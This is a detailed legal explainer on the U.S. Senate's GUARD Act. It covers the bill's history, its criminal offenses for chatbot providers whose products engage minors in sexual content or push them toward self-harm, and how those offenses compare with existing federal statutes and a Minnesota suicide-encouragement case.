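# The GUARD Act's criminal penalties for chatbots that expose minors to sexual content or self-harm

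## What the GUARD Act is and how it reached the Senate floor

The GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, S. 3062) is a U.S. Senate bill about chatbots and children. The bill would make it a federal crime to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit exchanges or induces them to harm themselves or others. It would also bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, lead the effort. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22-0 on 30 April 2026. It is not law, and as of early December 2026 the press had reported no full Senate vote on it.

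The current text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) is the version the committee reported to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. It would create two crimes in a new section 91 of title 18, the federal criminal code, one concerning sexual content and the other concerning suicide, self-injury and violence. Both would apply to every chatbot, defined as software that takes open-ended input and gives responses that are not fully predetermined. The definition excludes only narrow tools, such as a shop's returns assistant that cannot talk about anything else.

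The ban on minors covers only AI companions, which the reported text defines as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user by showing attachment, drawing out emotional disclosures, or keeping up a persona. Anyone who makes a companion publicly available (the provider) would have to give each user an account and check that the user is an adult. Providers could use an identity document, a bank or phone account based on one, or another commercially reasonable method, but a typed birth date would not be enough. On the day the law took effect, providers would have to freeze all existing companion accounts until the holders passed the check.

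The remaining duties are disclosures that apply to all public chatbots. Each conversation would have to open with a notice that the user is talking to an AI system. Chatbots would also have to display, and repeat at reasonable intervals, a second notice that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

### From the hearing to the committee vote

Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI legislation since 2023, but the GUARD Act came from a September 2025 hearing of the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, which Hawley chairs. Three parents, Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and Mandy Furniss, spoke there. In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, published by his office, Blumenthal says the hearing led directly to the bill. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after using the companion service Character.AI.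 According to the education news site K-12 Dive, she testified that chatbots had manipulated and "sexually groomed" him in his last months. By the time of the hearing, Garcia and Raine had also sued the companies concerned.

Hawley filed the bill on 28 October 2025 with five cosponsors. The introduced text is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025). Parents joined the senators at a press conference that day. In the press release, Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Hawley said that more than 70 percent of American children were using "these AI products," and Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship. Murphy's figure looks far too high for what he described. A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cited by K-12 Dive,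 found that one in three teens had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that included role-playing and conversation practice as well as friendship.

The bill quickly gained support from both parties. Hawley's office counted eleven cosponsors on 10 December (*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025), and the reported text lists nineteen: thirteen Democrats and six Republicans.

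The committee held a markup on 30 April 2026, a meeting to amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. Hawley offered a manager's amendment, a sponsor's rewrite that usually reflects bargaining before the meeting. This one, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), replaced the bill's entire text. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026), members adopted the amendment by unanimous consent and then approved the bill 22-0, with six votes cast by proxy. At the same meeting, they split 12-10 along party lines on several judicial nominees. Ted Cruz and Adam Schiff, who two days earlier had introduced a rival bill built around parental controls, both voted for the GUARD Act.

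Before the markup, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" and warned that age checks would create stores of sensitive personal data that criminals could steal, Roll Call reported. The manager's amendment partly addressed that objection by confining the checks to companions, but adults who use companions would still have to prove their age. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected after the vote. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) describes the bill as in effect a ban on minors using chatbots at all. Hawley denies this. At the markup he called the bill's approach "very modest", according to Duball, in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, and said that providers could still offer children age-appropriate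 chatbots for learning and leisure. Hawley appears to be right about the reported text, because the ban covers only companions. But a general-purpose assistant that responds warmly when a teenager confides in it might meet the definition of a companion, and a cautious provider might then bar minors from the whole product.

### What the manager's amendment changed

| | Introduced text (28 October 2025) | Reported text (11 May 2026) |
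|---|---|---|
| Who can commit the crimes | Anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available |
| Sexual-content offense | Chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors to sexual conduct or imagery | Chatbot actually engages minors in such conduct, or presents it to them erotically |
| Self-harm and violence offense | Chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces the harm; no mention of minors | Chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors |
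| Maximum criminal fine | $100,000 per offense | $250,000 per offense |
| Maximum civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Accounts and age checks | Users of all chatbots | Users of AI companions |
| "Not a human" notice | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas; any rules necessary to carry out the Act | No subpoena clause; rules to carry out the civil duties and the Act's amendments to other law (section 91 among them), but no requirement on providers that the Act or those amendments do not expressly authorize |

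Much of the press coverage of the vote describes the earlier version of the bill, shown in the left-hand column. K-12 Dive reported after the markup that companies would face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 and that all chatbot users would have to verify their age; neither was still true. Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, also reported age checks for all chatbots, and it dated the vote to 29 April. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* described a crime of "knowingly" asking children for sexual content, which leaves out recklessness. Even the sponsor's outline from October 2025 referred to companies that "knowingly" offer such AI companions to minors, although the introduced text already covered reckless providers and chatbots of every kind. A summary that mentions a $100,000 fine, half-hourly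 reminders or a chatbot that merely "poses a risk" describes the version that the committee discarded.

The committee also left no official explanation of its choices. Senate committees often publish a written report explaining a bill's clauses, which judges sometimes consult when a statute is unclear. The bill tracker wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* records that Chairman Chuck Grassley reported this bill "without written report". Anyone who wants to know why "encourages" became "induces" has to work from the two texts and the senators' remarks.

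### Waiting for a vote

The 11 May filing put the bill on the Senate's legislative calendar as No. 406. The calendar lists measures the Senate may take up, but does not set dates for debates or votes. In practice, the majority leader, South Dakota Republican John Thune, decides what reaches the floor. Hawley pressed Thune for an immediate vote and threatened to force the issue, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

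A single senator has few ways to advance a bill. He can ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but one objection can block the request. Blumenthal tried this shortly before the autumn recess with the Kids Online Safety Act, a separate bill on social media, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Without consent, a contested bill normally needs 60 votes to end debate and several days of floor time, which the majority leader must be willing to provide. The GUARD Act's twenty sponsors and clean committee vote suggest that it may have more trouble getting floor time than getting enough votes.

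The House of Representatives would also have to pass the same text. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a matching bill there, H.R. 8623, on the day of the Senate markup. Duball notes that children's online safety bills approved by the Senate have recently stalled in the House after amendments there broke up their bipartisan support.

Some online safety measures may instead pass as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on 17 November that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill includes a proposal by Hawley and Richard Durbin of Illinois to let more victims of online child sexual abuse sue platforms. This proposal is separate from the GUARD Act, which Mollenkamp did not list among the measures under consideration.

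The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. The GUARD Act's committee vote, calendar number and House companion would all lapse. Hawley could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. It would also lose Durbin, a cosponsor who retires in January. Because the crimes and duties would begin 180 days after enactment, even a law signed in December 2026 would not apply to providers before June 2027.

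### Crimes, civil penalties and states of mind

The reported text uses the figure $250,000 twice, once for a criminal fine and once for a civil penalty. To impose the fine, which is in section 91, a federal prosecutor must bring a charge and prove every element of it beyond a reasonable doubt. A provider that loses has a criminal conviction. The civil penalty applies to violations of the rules on age checks, the companion ban and disclosures. The Attorney General sues for it and ordinarily has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and a provider that loses owes money but has not committed a crime. Neither the criminal nor the civil provisions include prison, even for an individual.

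Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. American criminal law usually ranks these mental states in a way heavily influenced by the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Suppose a law makes it a crime to serve peanuts to an allergic guest, and a cook does so.

The highest level of fault is intent, as when a cook stirs peanuts into a guest's curry because he wants her to fall ill. He acts with knowledge, the next level down, if he wishes her no harm but has run out of the safe sauce and uses another that he knows contains peanuts. He is reckless if a waiter has warned him that the sauce often contains peanuts and the jar is within reach, but he takes the chance without reading the label because the kitchen is busy. He has then consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.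 He is negligent if he never thinks of the risk, although any careful cook would have thought of it and checked. Under strict liability, the lowest level, his state of mind doesn't matter. He is guilty because the dish contained peanuts, even if he read the label and phoned the supplier and both were wrong.

Prosecutors can generally prove a less culpable mental state by proving a more culpable one, so the minimum that a statute requires is what matters. For both crimes in section 91, that minimum is reckless disregard. A provider that saw the warning signs and carried on might commit either crime, but even extreme carelessness would not be enough if the provider never suspected what its chatbot was doing with minors.

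Most providers are companies, and a company has no mind of its own, so federal law attributes the acts and mental states of employees to their employer. The Supreme Court approved this method in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, when it upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its traffic managers had arranged for sugar shippers. Under the rule that developed from that case, a corporation is guilty if an employee or agent of any rank commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Courts have upheld convictions even where the company had forbidden the conduct. If the cook works for a restaurant chain and skips the label to keep orders moving, the chain can be guilty along with him.

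Knowledge in a large firm is often split between teams, such as one that reads complaints and another that runs the product. In 1987 a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Bank of New England*, allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Some later courts have doubted that pieces of knowledge that are innocent on their own can amount to a guilty mind when combined. A chatbot's output cannot supply the missing knowledge, since the software is neither an employee nor a legal person. Prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or recklessness among the people who offered the chatbot to the public.

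## The sexual-content offense and the federal crimes it would join

Under section 91(b), a provider commits the sexual-content offense by making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot does either of two things. Under paragraph (A), the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or obscene material, or erotically describes or simulates it to them. Under paragraph (B), it makes certain erotic material available to a minor.

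### Making a chatbot publicly available

Sending an obscene picture to a child is already a crime. Under section 91(b), a provider can commit a crime without anyone at the company sending, writing or even seeing anything sexual. The provider's own act is an ordinary commercial one, which becomes criminal because of what the chatbot does with minors and what the provider knows or suspects about it.

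The bill does not define "publicly available". The term clearly covers an app that anyone can download, but not an assistant that a hospital runs for its own staff. A chatbot that a school district licenses for its pupils is harder to classify, because thousands of minors can use it but the general public cannot. The bill's civil duties apply to chatbots made publicly available "to end consumers", but section 91 omits those words. A court might infer from the omission that the crime also covers chatbots offered openly to businesses or software developers.

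The provider must offer the chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "engages" minors. Because the verb is in the present tense, the crime can't begin on the day a new chatbot launches, when no minor has used it yet. The more likely defendant is a provider that keeps a chatbot online after complaints, chat logs or news reports have revealed the problem.

Unlike most comparable federal crimes, section 91(b) also does not require proof of a link to interstate commerce. Congress has no general power to punish crime, so it usually makes prosecutors prove that the defendant used the mail, the internet or some other channel of trade between states. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools that had no such requirement and little connection to commerce. A provider could cite *Lopez* to challenge section 91(b), but the challenge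 would probably fail because offering software to the public online is usually commercial activity in itself.

### What counts as sexually explicit conduct

For its central term the reported text borrows section 2256(2)(A), from the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, the definitions that govern federal child pornography law. Sexually explicit conduct there means any of these acts, actual or simulated:

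- sexual intercourse, whether genital, oral or anal, between people of any sex
- bestiality
- masturbation
- sadistic or masochistic abuse
- lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals or pubic area

The list leaves out much that many parents would object to. A chatbot that flirts with a 13-year-old, declares its love or describes a kiss has not described sexually explicit conduct. Katie Britt of Alabama, another lead sponsor, joined Hawley and other senators in writing to Meta after reports that the company's chatbots were having "sensual" conversations with children, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Such conversations would fall outside this definition unless they described one of the listed acts. The companion ban might still cover them, but breaching it leads to a civil penalty.

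Congress wrote the definition for photographs and films, and some of it fits text poorly. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a case about offers of child pornography, the Supreme Court explained that "simulated" intercourse need not have taken place but must be explicitly portrayed, not merely suggested. That reading would exclude a chatbot's story that implies sex without depicting it.

"Lascivious exhibition" is harder to apply. Many federal courts use a six-factor list from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 California case, which includes the setting, the pose and whether the image seems designed to arouse the viewer. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a narrower view in *United States v. Hillie*. It required the display itself to convey that someone or something in the image exhibits sexual desire or an inclination toward sexual activity. Both tests were written for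 images, so a jury would have to adapt its court's test to prose, which has no pose or camera angle.

The introduced text cited section 2256 as a whole, including a second, narrower definition for certain computer-generated images. Under that definition, some of the acts must be "graphic", meaning that a viewer can see the genitals or pubic area. A provider might have argued that the narrower definition governs chatbots because everything they produce is computer-generated. The manager's amendment ruled out that argument by citing only paragraph (2)(A).

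### What obscenity adds

Paragraph (A) also covers "obscene material", which has a separate legal meaning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Obscenity* sets out the test that the Supreme Court adopted in *Miller v. California* (1973) and refined in later cases. Material is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

1. The average person, applying contemporary adult community standards, would find that the material as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, nudity or excretion.
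2. By the same standards, it depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
3. A reasonable person would find that, as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Words alone can meet this test, as the Supreme Court held on the same day as *Miller* in *Kaplan v. California*, which concerned a book without pictures. But a chat has no obvious "whole". A jury might judge one reply, one evening's conversation or a story that a user and a chatbot wrote together over several months. A provider would usually prefer the longest unit, in which pages of plot surround an explicit passage, while a prosecutor would prefer the shortest.

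The obscenity clause in paragraph (A) adds little. Because "or" joins the two categories, an erotic description of a listed act counts whether or not it is obscene. The clause matters only for obscene material that includes no listed act, such as some patently offensive depictions of excretion. The paragraph ends with "as applicable", apparently because its verbs do not all fit both objects. For example, a chatbot can engage a minor in conduct, but it is less clear how it would engage one in material.

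### The word "erotically"

Section 91(b) uses "erotically" five times, but the bill never defines it. The manager's amendment, which the Senate Judiciary Committee posted after the markup, added the word to the introduced text. It is evidently meant to exclude non-erotic descriptions from the crime. Without it, a chatbot that explained contraception to a 15-year-old, or helped a pupil discuss a novel with a rape scene, would be describing sexually explicit conduct to a minor.

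Judges would have to decide what makes a description erotic. In ordinary English, an erotic description is one that is meant to arouse sexual desire or tends to do so. A test based on purpose is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no purposes that the law recognizes, so prosecutors might point to the provider's instructions to the model or to the user's request. If the test is based on effect, it depends on whose reaction counts, and the bill does not specify whether that person is an average adult, an average teenager or the minor in the conversation. Courts might instead consider tone and ask whether the language resembles erotica more than a textbook.

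Whichever reading courts chose, "erotic" would be broader than "obscene". In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), the Supreme Court held that material arousing only normal, healthy sexual desire is not prurient, so a tender but explicit love scene can be erotic without being obscene. The Justice Department's guide might still lead a court to treat the terms as equivalent, because "erotic" is among the words it uses to define prurient interest.

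Section 91(b) also has no exception for serious value. Suppose a 17-year-old asks a writing assistant for help with a romance novel, and it drafts an explicit scene between two adults. The assistant has arguably described sexually explicit conduct erotically to a minor, even if the scene has literary merit. No federal obscenity law would stop a bookshop from selling the same teenager a published novel with a comparable scene. The Constitution protects much of this speech for adults, and how far Congress may restrict it for minors is a First Amendment question.

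The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted in an article that Techdirt reposted as *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026) that smaller developers in particular might block younger users or disable conversational features "rather than risk severe penalties under vague standards". The mental-state requirement gives careful providers some protection. But a lawyer advising a small company could not say with confidence how explicit a love story for teenagers is allowed to be, and blocking teenagers would cost the company less.

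### Material that depicts a depiction

Paragraph (B) appears to be about images, but its wording is faulty. It applies when a chatbot makes available to a minor "any material that erotically depicts", describes or simulates a "visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct". Read literally, this covers only representations of a picture. An erotic paragraph about a pornographic photograph would qualify, but the photograph itself might not, because it depicts people having sex rather than a picture of them.

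Comparing the two versions suggests how this happened. The U.S. Senate bill as introduced addressed chatbots that might persuade minors to "create or transmit any visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct. The phrase "visual depiction" made sense there because it referred to the photograph a minor would take or send. The manager's amendment kept that phrase but put new verbs in front of it that already expressed the idea of depicting.

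Britt's office summarized the paragraph as covering chatbots that make "depictions of such conduct available" to minors, which is almost certainly what the sponsors meant. A court might read the text that way to avoid an absurd result. But judges give little weight to press releases, and if a criminal statute is still seriously ambiguous after they have tried every other way to interpret it, they resolve the doubt in the defendant's favor. A prosecutor with a case about images could instead use paragraph (A) and argue that a generated picture "simulates" sexual conduct to the minor. The argument is plausible, but paragraph (A) does not include the verb "depicts".

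The second branch of paragraph (B) covers visual depictions described in section 1466A(a), the law on obscene images of child sexual abuse. It adds almost nothing, because every act in section 1466A(a) is also on the list in section 2256(2)(A), so the first branch already covers those images. Replacing the entire opening of (B) with "any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct" would fix both problems.

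### From "poses a risk" to "engages"

The introduced text would have made it a crime to design, develop or make available a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it "poses a risk" of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexual conduct. The offense did not require that a minor use the chatbot. Almost any general-purpose language model poses some such risk because users keep finding ways around its safeguards, and its developer generally knows this.

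The standard also involved two layers of uncertainty, because recklessness means disregarding a risk and the introduced text applied it to the risk that there was a risk. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objected that criminal liability rested on a vague standard. A company's own safety tests could have been used as evidence against it. If an engineer recorded that a model produced sexual content for a simulated 14-year-old in three of 1,000 trials, that record would have documented the company's knowledge of a risk, and a cautious legal department might have preferred not to run the trials.

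Under the reported text, prosecutors must prove that the chatbot actually does one of the things listed in (A) or (B). Test results can still show what the provider knew or suspected, but they no longer prove that the chatbot does any of those things. To prove that, prosecutors would need evidence from conversations with real minors.

Removing "design" and "develop" narrows both when the crime can occur and who can commit it. Under the text introduced in 2025, a person could commit the crime before any product reached the public, and the wording covered an engineer who worked only on the model. The reported text applies only when a product is offered to the public. A laboratory that keeps its model in-house commits no offense under section 91(b), and one that licenses its model for another company's app has a stronger defense than it would have had under the introduced text.

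The amendment "softened" the prohibition on sexual conversations with minors, as Roll Call reported, by changing the risk standard, but it also broadened the crime. The verbs in the introduced text, "soliciting, encouraging, or inducing", all describe a chatbot that prompts a minor to do something. The reported text also covers a chatbot that erotically describes a listed act at the minor's request. This may be the more common case, because most general-purpose chatbots respond to requests.

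The amendment also dropped the introduced text's express coverage of chatbots that might solicit minors to make or send sexual images of themselves. Under the reported text, a chatbot that persuades a 14-year-old to pose for such a picture may have engaged the minor in lascivious exhibition, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct. If the 14-year-old refuses, the request alone is probably not covered.

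### The crimes already in the federal code

Four sections of title 18 of the U.S. Code cover related conduct. Section 2422(b) defines enticement, and section 2252A covers child pornography. The other two are section 1470, *Transfer of obscene material to minors* (2021), and section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. A fifth crime, in section 223(d) of title 47, the communications title, covers obscene communications sent or displayed to minors online.

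| Crime | Conduct | Mental state | Does text alone count? | Prison, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enticement, 2422(b) | Persuading, inducing, enticing or coercing someone under 18 into prostitution or criminal sexual activity | Knowing | Yes, as the means of persuasion | 10 years to life |
| Transfer of obscene material, 1470 | Transferring obscene matter to someone under 16 | Knowing, including knowledge that the recipient is under 16 | Yes, if obscene | Up to 10 years |
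| Obscene images of child sexual abuse, 1466A | Producing, distributing, receiving or possessing them | Knowing | No | 5 to 20 years; up to 10 for simple possession, or 20 in some cases |
| Child pornography, 2252A | Distributing, receiving, selling or possessing it, among other acts | Knowing | No, except when advertising or soliciting such images | 5 to 20 years for distribution; up to 10 for possession, or 20 if a child shown is under 12 |
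| Obscene communications to minors, 47 U.S.C. 223(d) | Sending or displaying them online to someone under 18 | Knowing | Yes, if obscene | Up to 2 years |
| GUARD Act, 91(b) | Making publicly available a chatbot that does the sexual acts in (A) or (B) | Knowing or reckless | Yes, obscene or not | None |

Enticement carries the longest prison terms in the table. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court records, counted 288 prosecutions under section 2422 in the first six months of fiscal year 2026 (*Coercion and enticement*). That total includes cases under subsection (a), which concerns travel for illegal sex. In the typical online case, an adult uses messages to try to arrange sex with a minor. The messages don't have to be obscene. A friendly invitation can be enough if the defendant is trying to bring about "sexual activity for which any person can be charged" with a crime.

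Courts disagree about whether that activity must involve physical contact between people. In *United States v. Taylor* (2011), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that it must, and overturned the conviction of a man who had tried to persuade a supposed 13-year-old girl to masturbate. A year later, in *United States v. Fugit*, the appeals court in Richmond held that contact is unnecessary.

Section 1470 is closer to the GUARD Act's subject because it protects the young person who receives sexual material. Prosecutors rarely use it as the main charge. TRAC's *Transfer of obscene material to minors* counts 12 prosecutions in the first eight months of fiscal 2026. TRAC generally classifies cases by their lead charge, so the figure probably omits cases in which a section 1470 charge accompanied an enticement charge.

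The limited use may also reflect how much the government must prove. Under the model jury instruction *Transfer of Obscene Materials to Minors*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, the government must show that the defendant knowingly transferred the material to "the person listed" and knew that this person was under 16. Section 1470 therefore does not protect 16- and 17-year-olds.

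Sections 1466A and 2252A mainly concern the children shown in images, and an adult who receives the images can also be guilty. Section 2252A covers pictures made with real minors, computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from them, and pictures altered to show an identifiable minor. Drawings and cartoons cannot count as "indistinguishable", but section 1466A covers them, along with sculptures and paintings, even if the child shown does not exist. Those images must be obscene or, if they show one of a shorter list of graphic acts, lack serious value.

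One clause of section 2252A does focus on the recipient. It punishes anyone who knowingly gives a minor an image that appears to show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, in order to persuade the recipient to do something illegal. Abusers sometimes use such images to make a child think that the conduct is normal. The clause could apply to a person who used an image generator this way, but it requires that a human have the illegal purpose.

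Section 223(d) fits chatbots most closely. It protects everyone under 18, applies to any "comment, request, suggestion, proposal, image, or other communication", and covers material displayed where minors can see it as well as material sent to a particular person. It also has defenses that the GUARD Act lacks. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that it took good-faith, reasonable and effective steps to keep minors away from the material, or that it required a verified credit card or an adult access code. An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if it knew of that conduct and approved it, or recklessly disregarded it.

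Section 223 was originally broader. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to transmit "indecent" communications to minors, but the Supreme Court held this part unconstitutional in 1997 (Congressional Research Service, 2009). Congress amended section 223(d) in 2003 to cover only obscenity and child pornography. The Justice Department's guide also lists the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which covered commercial websites that displayed material harmful to minors, but courts permanently blocked that law before it was enforced. Section 91(b) would therefore make providers criminally liable for sexual text that is not obscene, which Congress has twice tried to keep from minors online.

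### One conversation under each statute

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot their age and asks for a romantic role-play. The exchange becomes erotic and describes an act listed in section 2256, using only words. The chatbot does not ask for photographs or suggest meeting anyone. No employee reads the conversation. But the company's safety team has reported for months that the chatbot does this with users who say they are under 18, and managers have left it online unchanged.

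A charge of enticement would fail on two elements. No employee knowingly persuaded the teenager to do anything, since managers who tolerate a known fault are not themselves persuading a user. The role-play is also unlikely to be criminal sexual activity. A court in Chicago would require physical contact, and there was none. A court that followed *Fugit* would still need an offense with which someone could be charged, and an exchange of fictional text between a teenager and software is not obviously one.

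Section 1470 comes closer to applying. The teenager is under 16, the company's servers transferred the text, and a jury might find it obscene. The charge would probably fail because prosecutors couldn't prove that the company knew the teenager's age. The teenager told the software, but no employee knew that this user was 15. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The safety reports might support that argument about users in general, but section 1470 requires knowledge of the particular recipient's age. The case would be much stronger if a moderator had read the chat and let it continue.

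Sections 1466A and 2252A both fail at once, because the conversation contains no visual depiction and nobody advertised or solicited one.

The strongest existing charge is under section 223(d). The managers knew their service was displaying erotic text to minors, and prosecutors could argue that this general knowledge is enough when the charge concerns display rather than a message to one person. The good-faith defense would be hard to sustain after months of ignored reports. The case would then depend on whether the text was obscene. The jury would acquit the provider if it found that the text had serious literary value, or that it was explicit but not patently offensive.

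Section 91(b) removes that obstacle. The provider made the chatbot publicly available, the chatbot erotically described sexually explicit conduct to a minor, and the managers knew that it did so with minors. Prosecutors would not have to prove obscenity or that anyone knew about this particular 15-year-old. If the safety team's reports had been less definite, recklessness might be enough. Section 230, which shields online services from many civil suits, would not protect the provider from any of these charges because it does not limit federal criminal law.

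Small changes to the facts would change which sections apply. If the user were 17, section 1470 would no longer apply, but section 223(d) and section 91(b) still would. If the role-play never went beyond kissing, section 91(b) would almost certainly not apply either. If the chatbot generated a cartoon of a child in sexually explicit conduct, section 1466A could apply, but only if someone at the company knowingly produced or distributed such images.

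The result would also change if the 15-year-old were really an adult investigator. Police often pose as minors online, which they can do because sections 2422(b) and 1470 both punish attempts. Section 91(b) has no attempt clause, and federal law has no general attempt crime. An investigator's test account could help show what a provider had reason to suspect, but to prove that the chatbot engages minors, prosecutors would need conversations with actual minors, most likely from a family's devices or the company's logs.

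## The self-harm offense and existing crimes of encouraging suicide

Section 91(c), the bill's second crime, covers chatbots that push minors toward suicide, self-injury or violence. The provider's act, the mental state and the maximum fine are the same as for the sexual-content offense, but here prosecutors would have to prove that the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to do one of a few listed harmful acts.

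### The harms on the list

The reported text lists suicide, non-suicidal self-injury, "imminent unlawful physical or sexual violence" and homicide, but defines none of them. Non-suicidal self-injury is a clinical term for deliberately damaging one's own body without intending to die. Clinicians usually classify eating disorders separately, so a chatbot that urged a 14-year-old to stop eating would probably fall outside the offense.

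"Imminent" describes only the violence. The subsection therefore covers a chatbot that urges a boy to kill himself next month, but not one that urges him to beat up a classmate next month. Urging a minor to kill someone at a later date probably counts too, because homicide is listed separately, after the phrase about imminent violence. The drafters would have had little reason to list it if they meant only imminent killings, which are already imminent physical violence.

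The U.S. Senate bill as introduced did not mention homicide or require the violence to be unlawful, so a chatbot that told someone to hit back at an attacker might have violated it. The introduced text also protected users of every age. Under the reported text, urging a 19-year-old to commit suicide is not an offense, although some of the families now suing chatbot companies lost adult relatives.

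### From "encourages" to "induces"

As introduced, the bill applied to a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" the listed harms. The manager's amendment kept only "coerces." This changes which conversations the offense covers, and summaries that still describe a crime of "encouraging" suicide are out of date.

"Encourages" and "promotes" are broad terms. A person can encourage an act by approving of it or making someone feel brave enough to do it, without asking them to do it. A chatbot might promote suicide by presenting it favorably in a short story that was not written for any particular reader.

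To solicit is to ask or urge someone to do a particular thing. A solicitation is complete once the request reaches its audience, so prosecutors could rely on this verb even if the minor ignored the chatbot and came to no harm.

In ordinary English, inducing someone to do something means getting them to do it by persuasion or influence, so a person who refuses has not been induced. The federal enticement statute supports that reading, because it also uses "induces" but punishes attempts separately. If courts read the word this way, prosecutors relying on it would have to prove that a minor had acted on the chatbot's words.

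Coercion means overcoming someone's will, usually with threats. A companion chatbot might do this by threatening to abandon a lonely teenager or reveal their secrets. Some federal statutes define coercion in detail, but section 91(c) does not incorporate any of those definitions.

The boundary between soliciting and encouraging is less clear than the amendment suggests. The Model Penal Code defines solicitation as commanding, encouraging or requesting another person to commit a crime, with the purpose of bringing it about. A prosecutor could argue that encouraging one minor to do one specific act is still solicitation. The provider would reply that the committee deleted "encourages", and that courts are reluctant to restore words that Congress removed.

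None of the three verbs clearly covers a chatbot that answers a minor's question about how to commit suicide without urging the minor to do it. Many state laws would treat that as assisting suicide, but neither version of section 91(c) uses the word "assisting."

### Minnesota's line between encouraging and assisting

The Minnesota Supreme Court decided a leading American case on the subject, *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel*, in 2014 by distinguishing between encouraging suicide and assisting it. Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, answered posts on suicide websites while posing as a suicidal young woman. He won the trust of Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in England, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada. He urged both to kill themselves and falsely promised to do the same. Drybrough died in 2005 and Kajouji in 2008.

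Minnesota law made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide. The trial judge found that Melchert-Dinkel had advised and encouraged both victims. He appealed on free-speech grounds, and the state replied that the First Amendment did not protect what he had written.

The state argued that his messages were part of a crime or incited one, but both arguments failed because suicide was legal in Minnesota, England and Canada. The state also called the messages fraud, but the court saw no material advantage he had gained by lying.

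The court then considered whether each verb was narrow enough to serve the state's interest in preserving life. It defined assisting as providing a person with what they need to commit suicide, and held that speech alone can count as assisting if it instructs a particular individual. The court upheld the ban on assisting because it required a direct causal link between the speech and the death. It took "advise" to mean inform and "encourage" to mean give courage, confidence or hope. Neither verb required such a link, and both could apply to someone who supported suicide in a general discussion. The court struck out both words, as a note in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) records.

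Justice Alan Page agreed about the two words but dissented on the third. He thought assisting required a concrete act, such as supplying materials, and that the majority's reading might make some books criminal. The Dorf on Law blog post *Suicide, Speech, and the Constitution* (2014) also concluded that the majority was wrong, but it questioned the decision to strike down the ban on encouragement.

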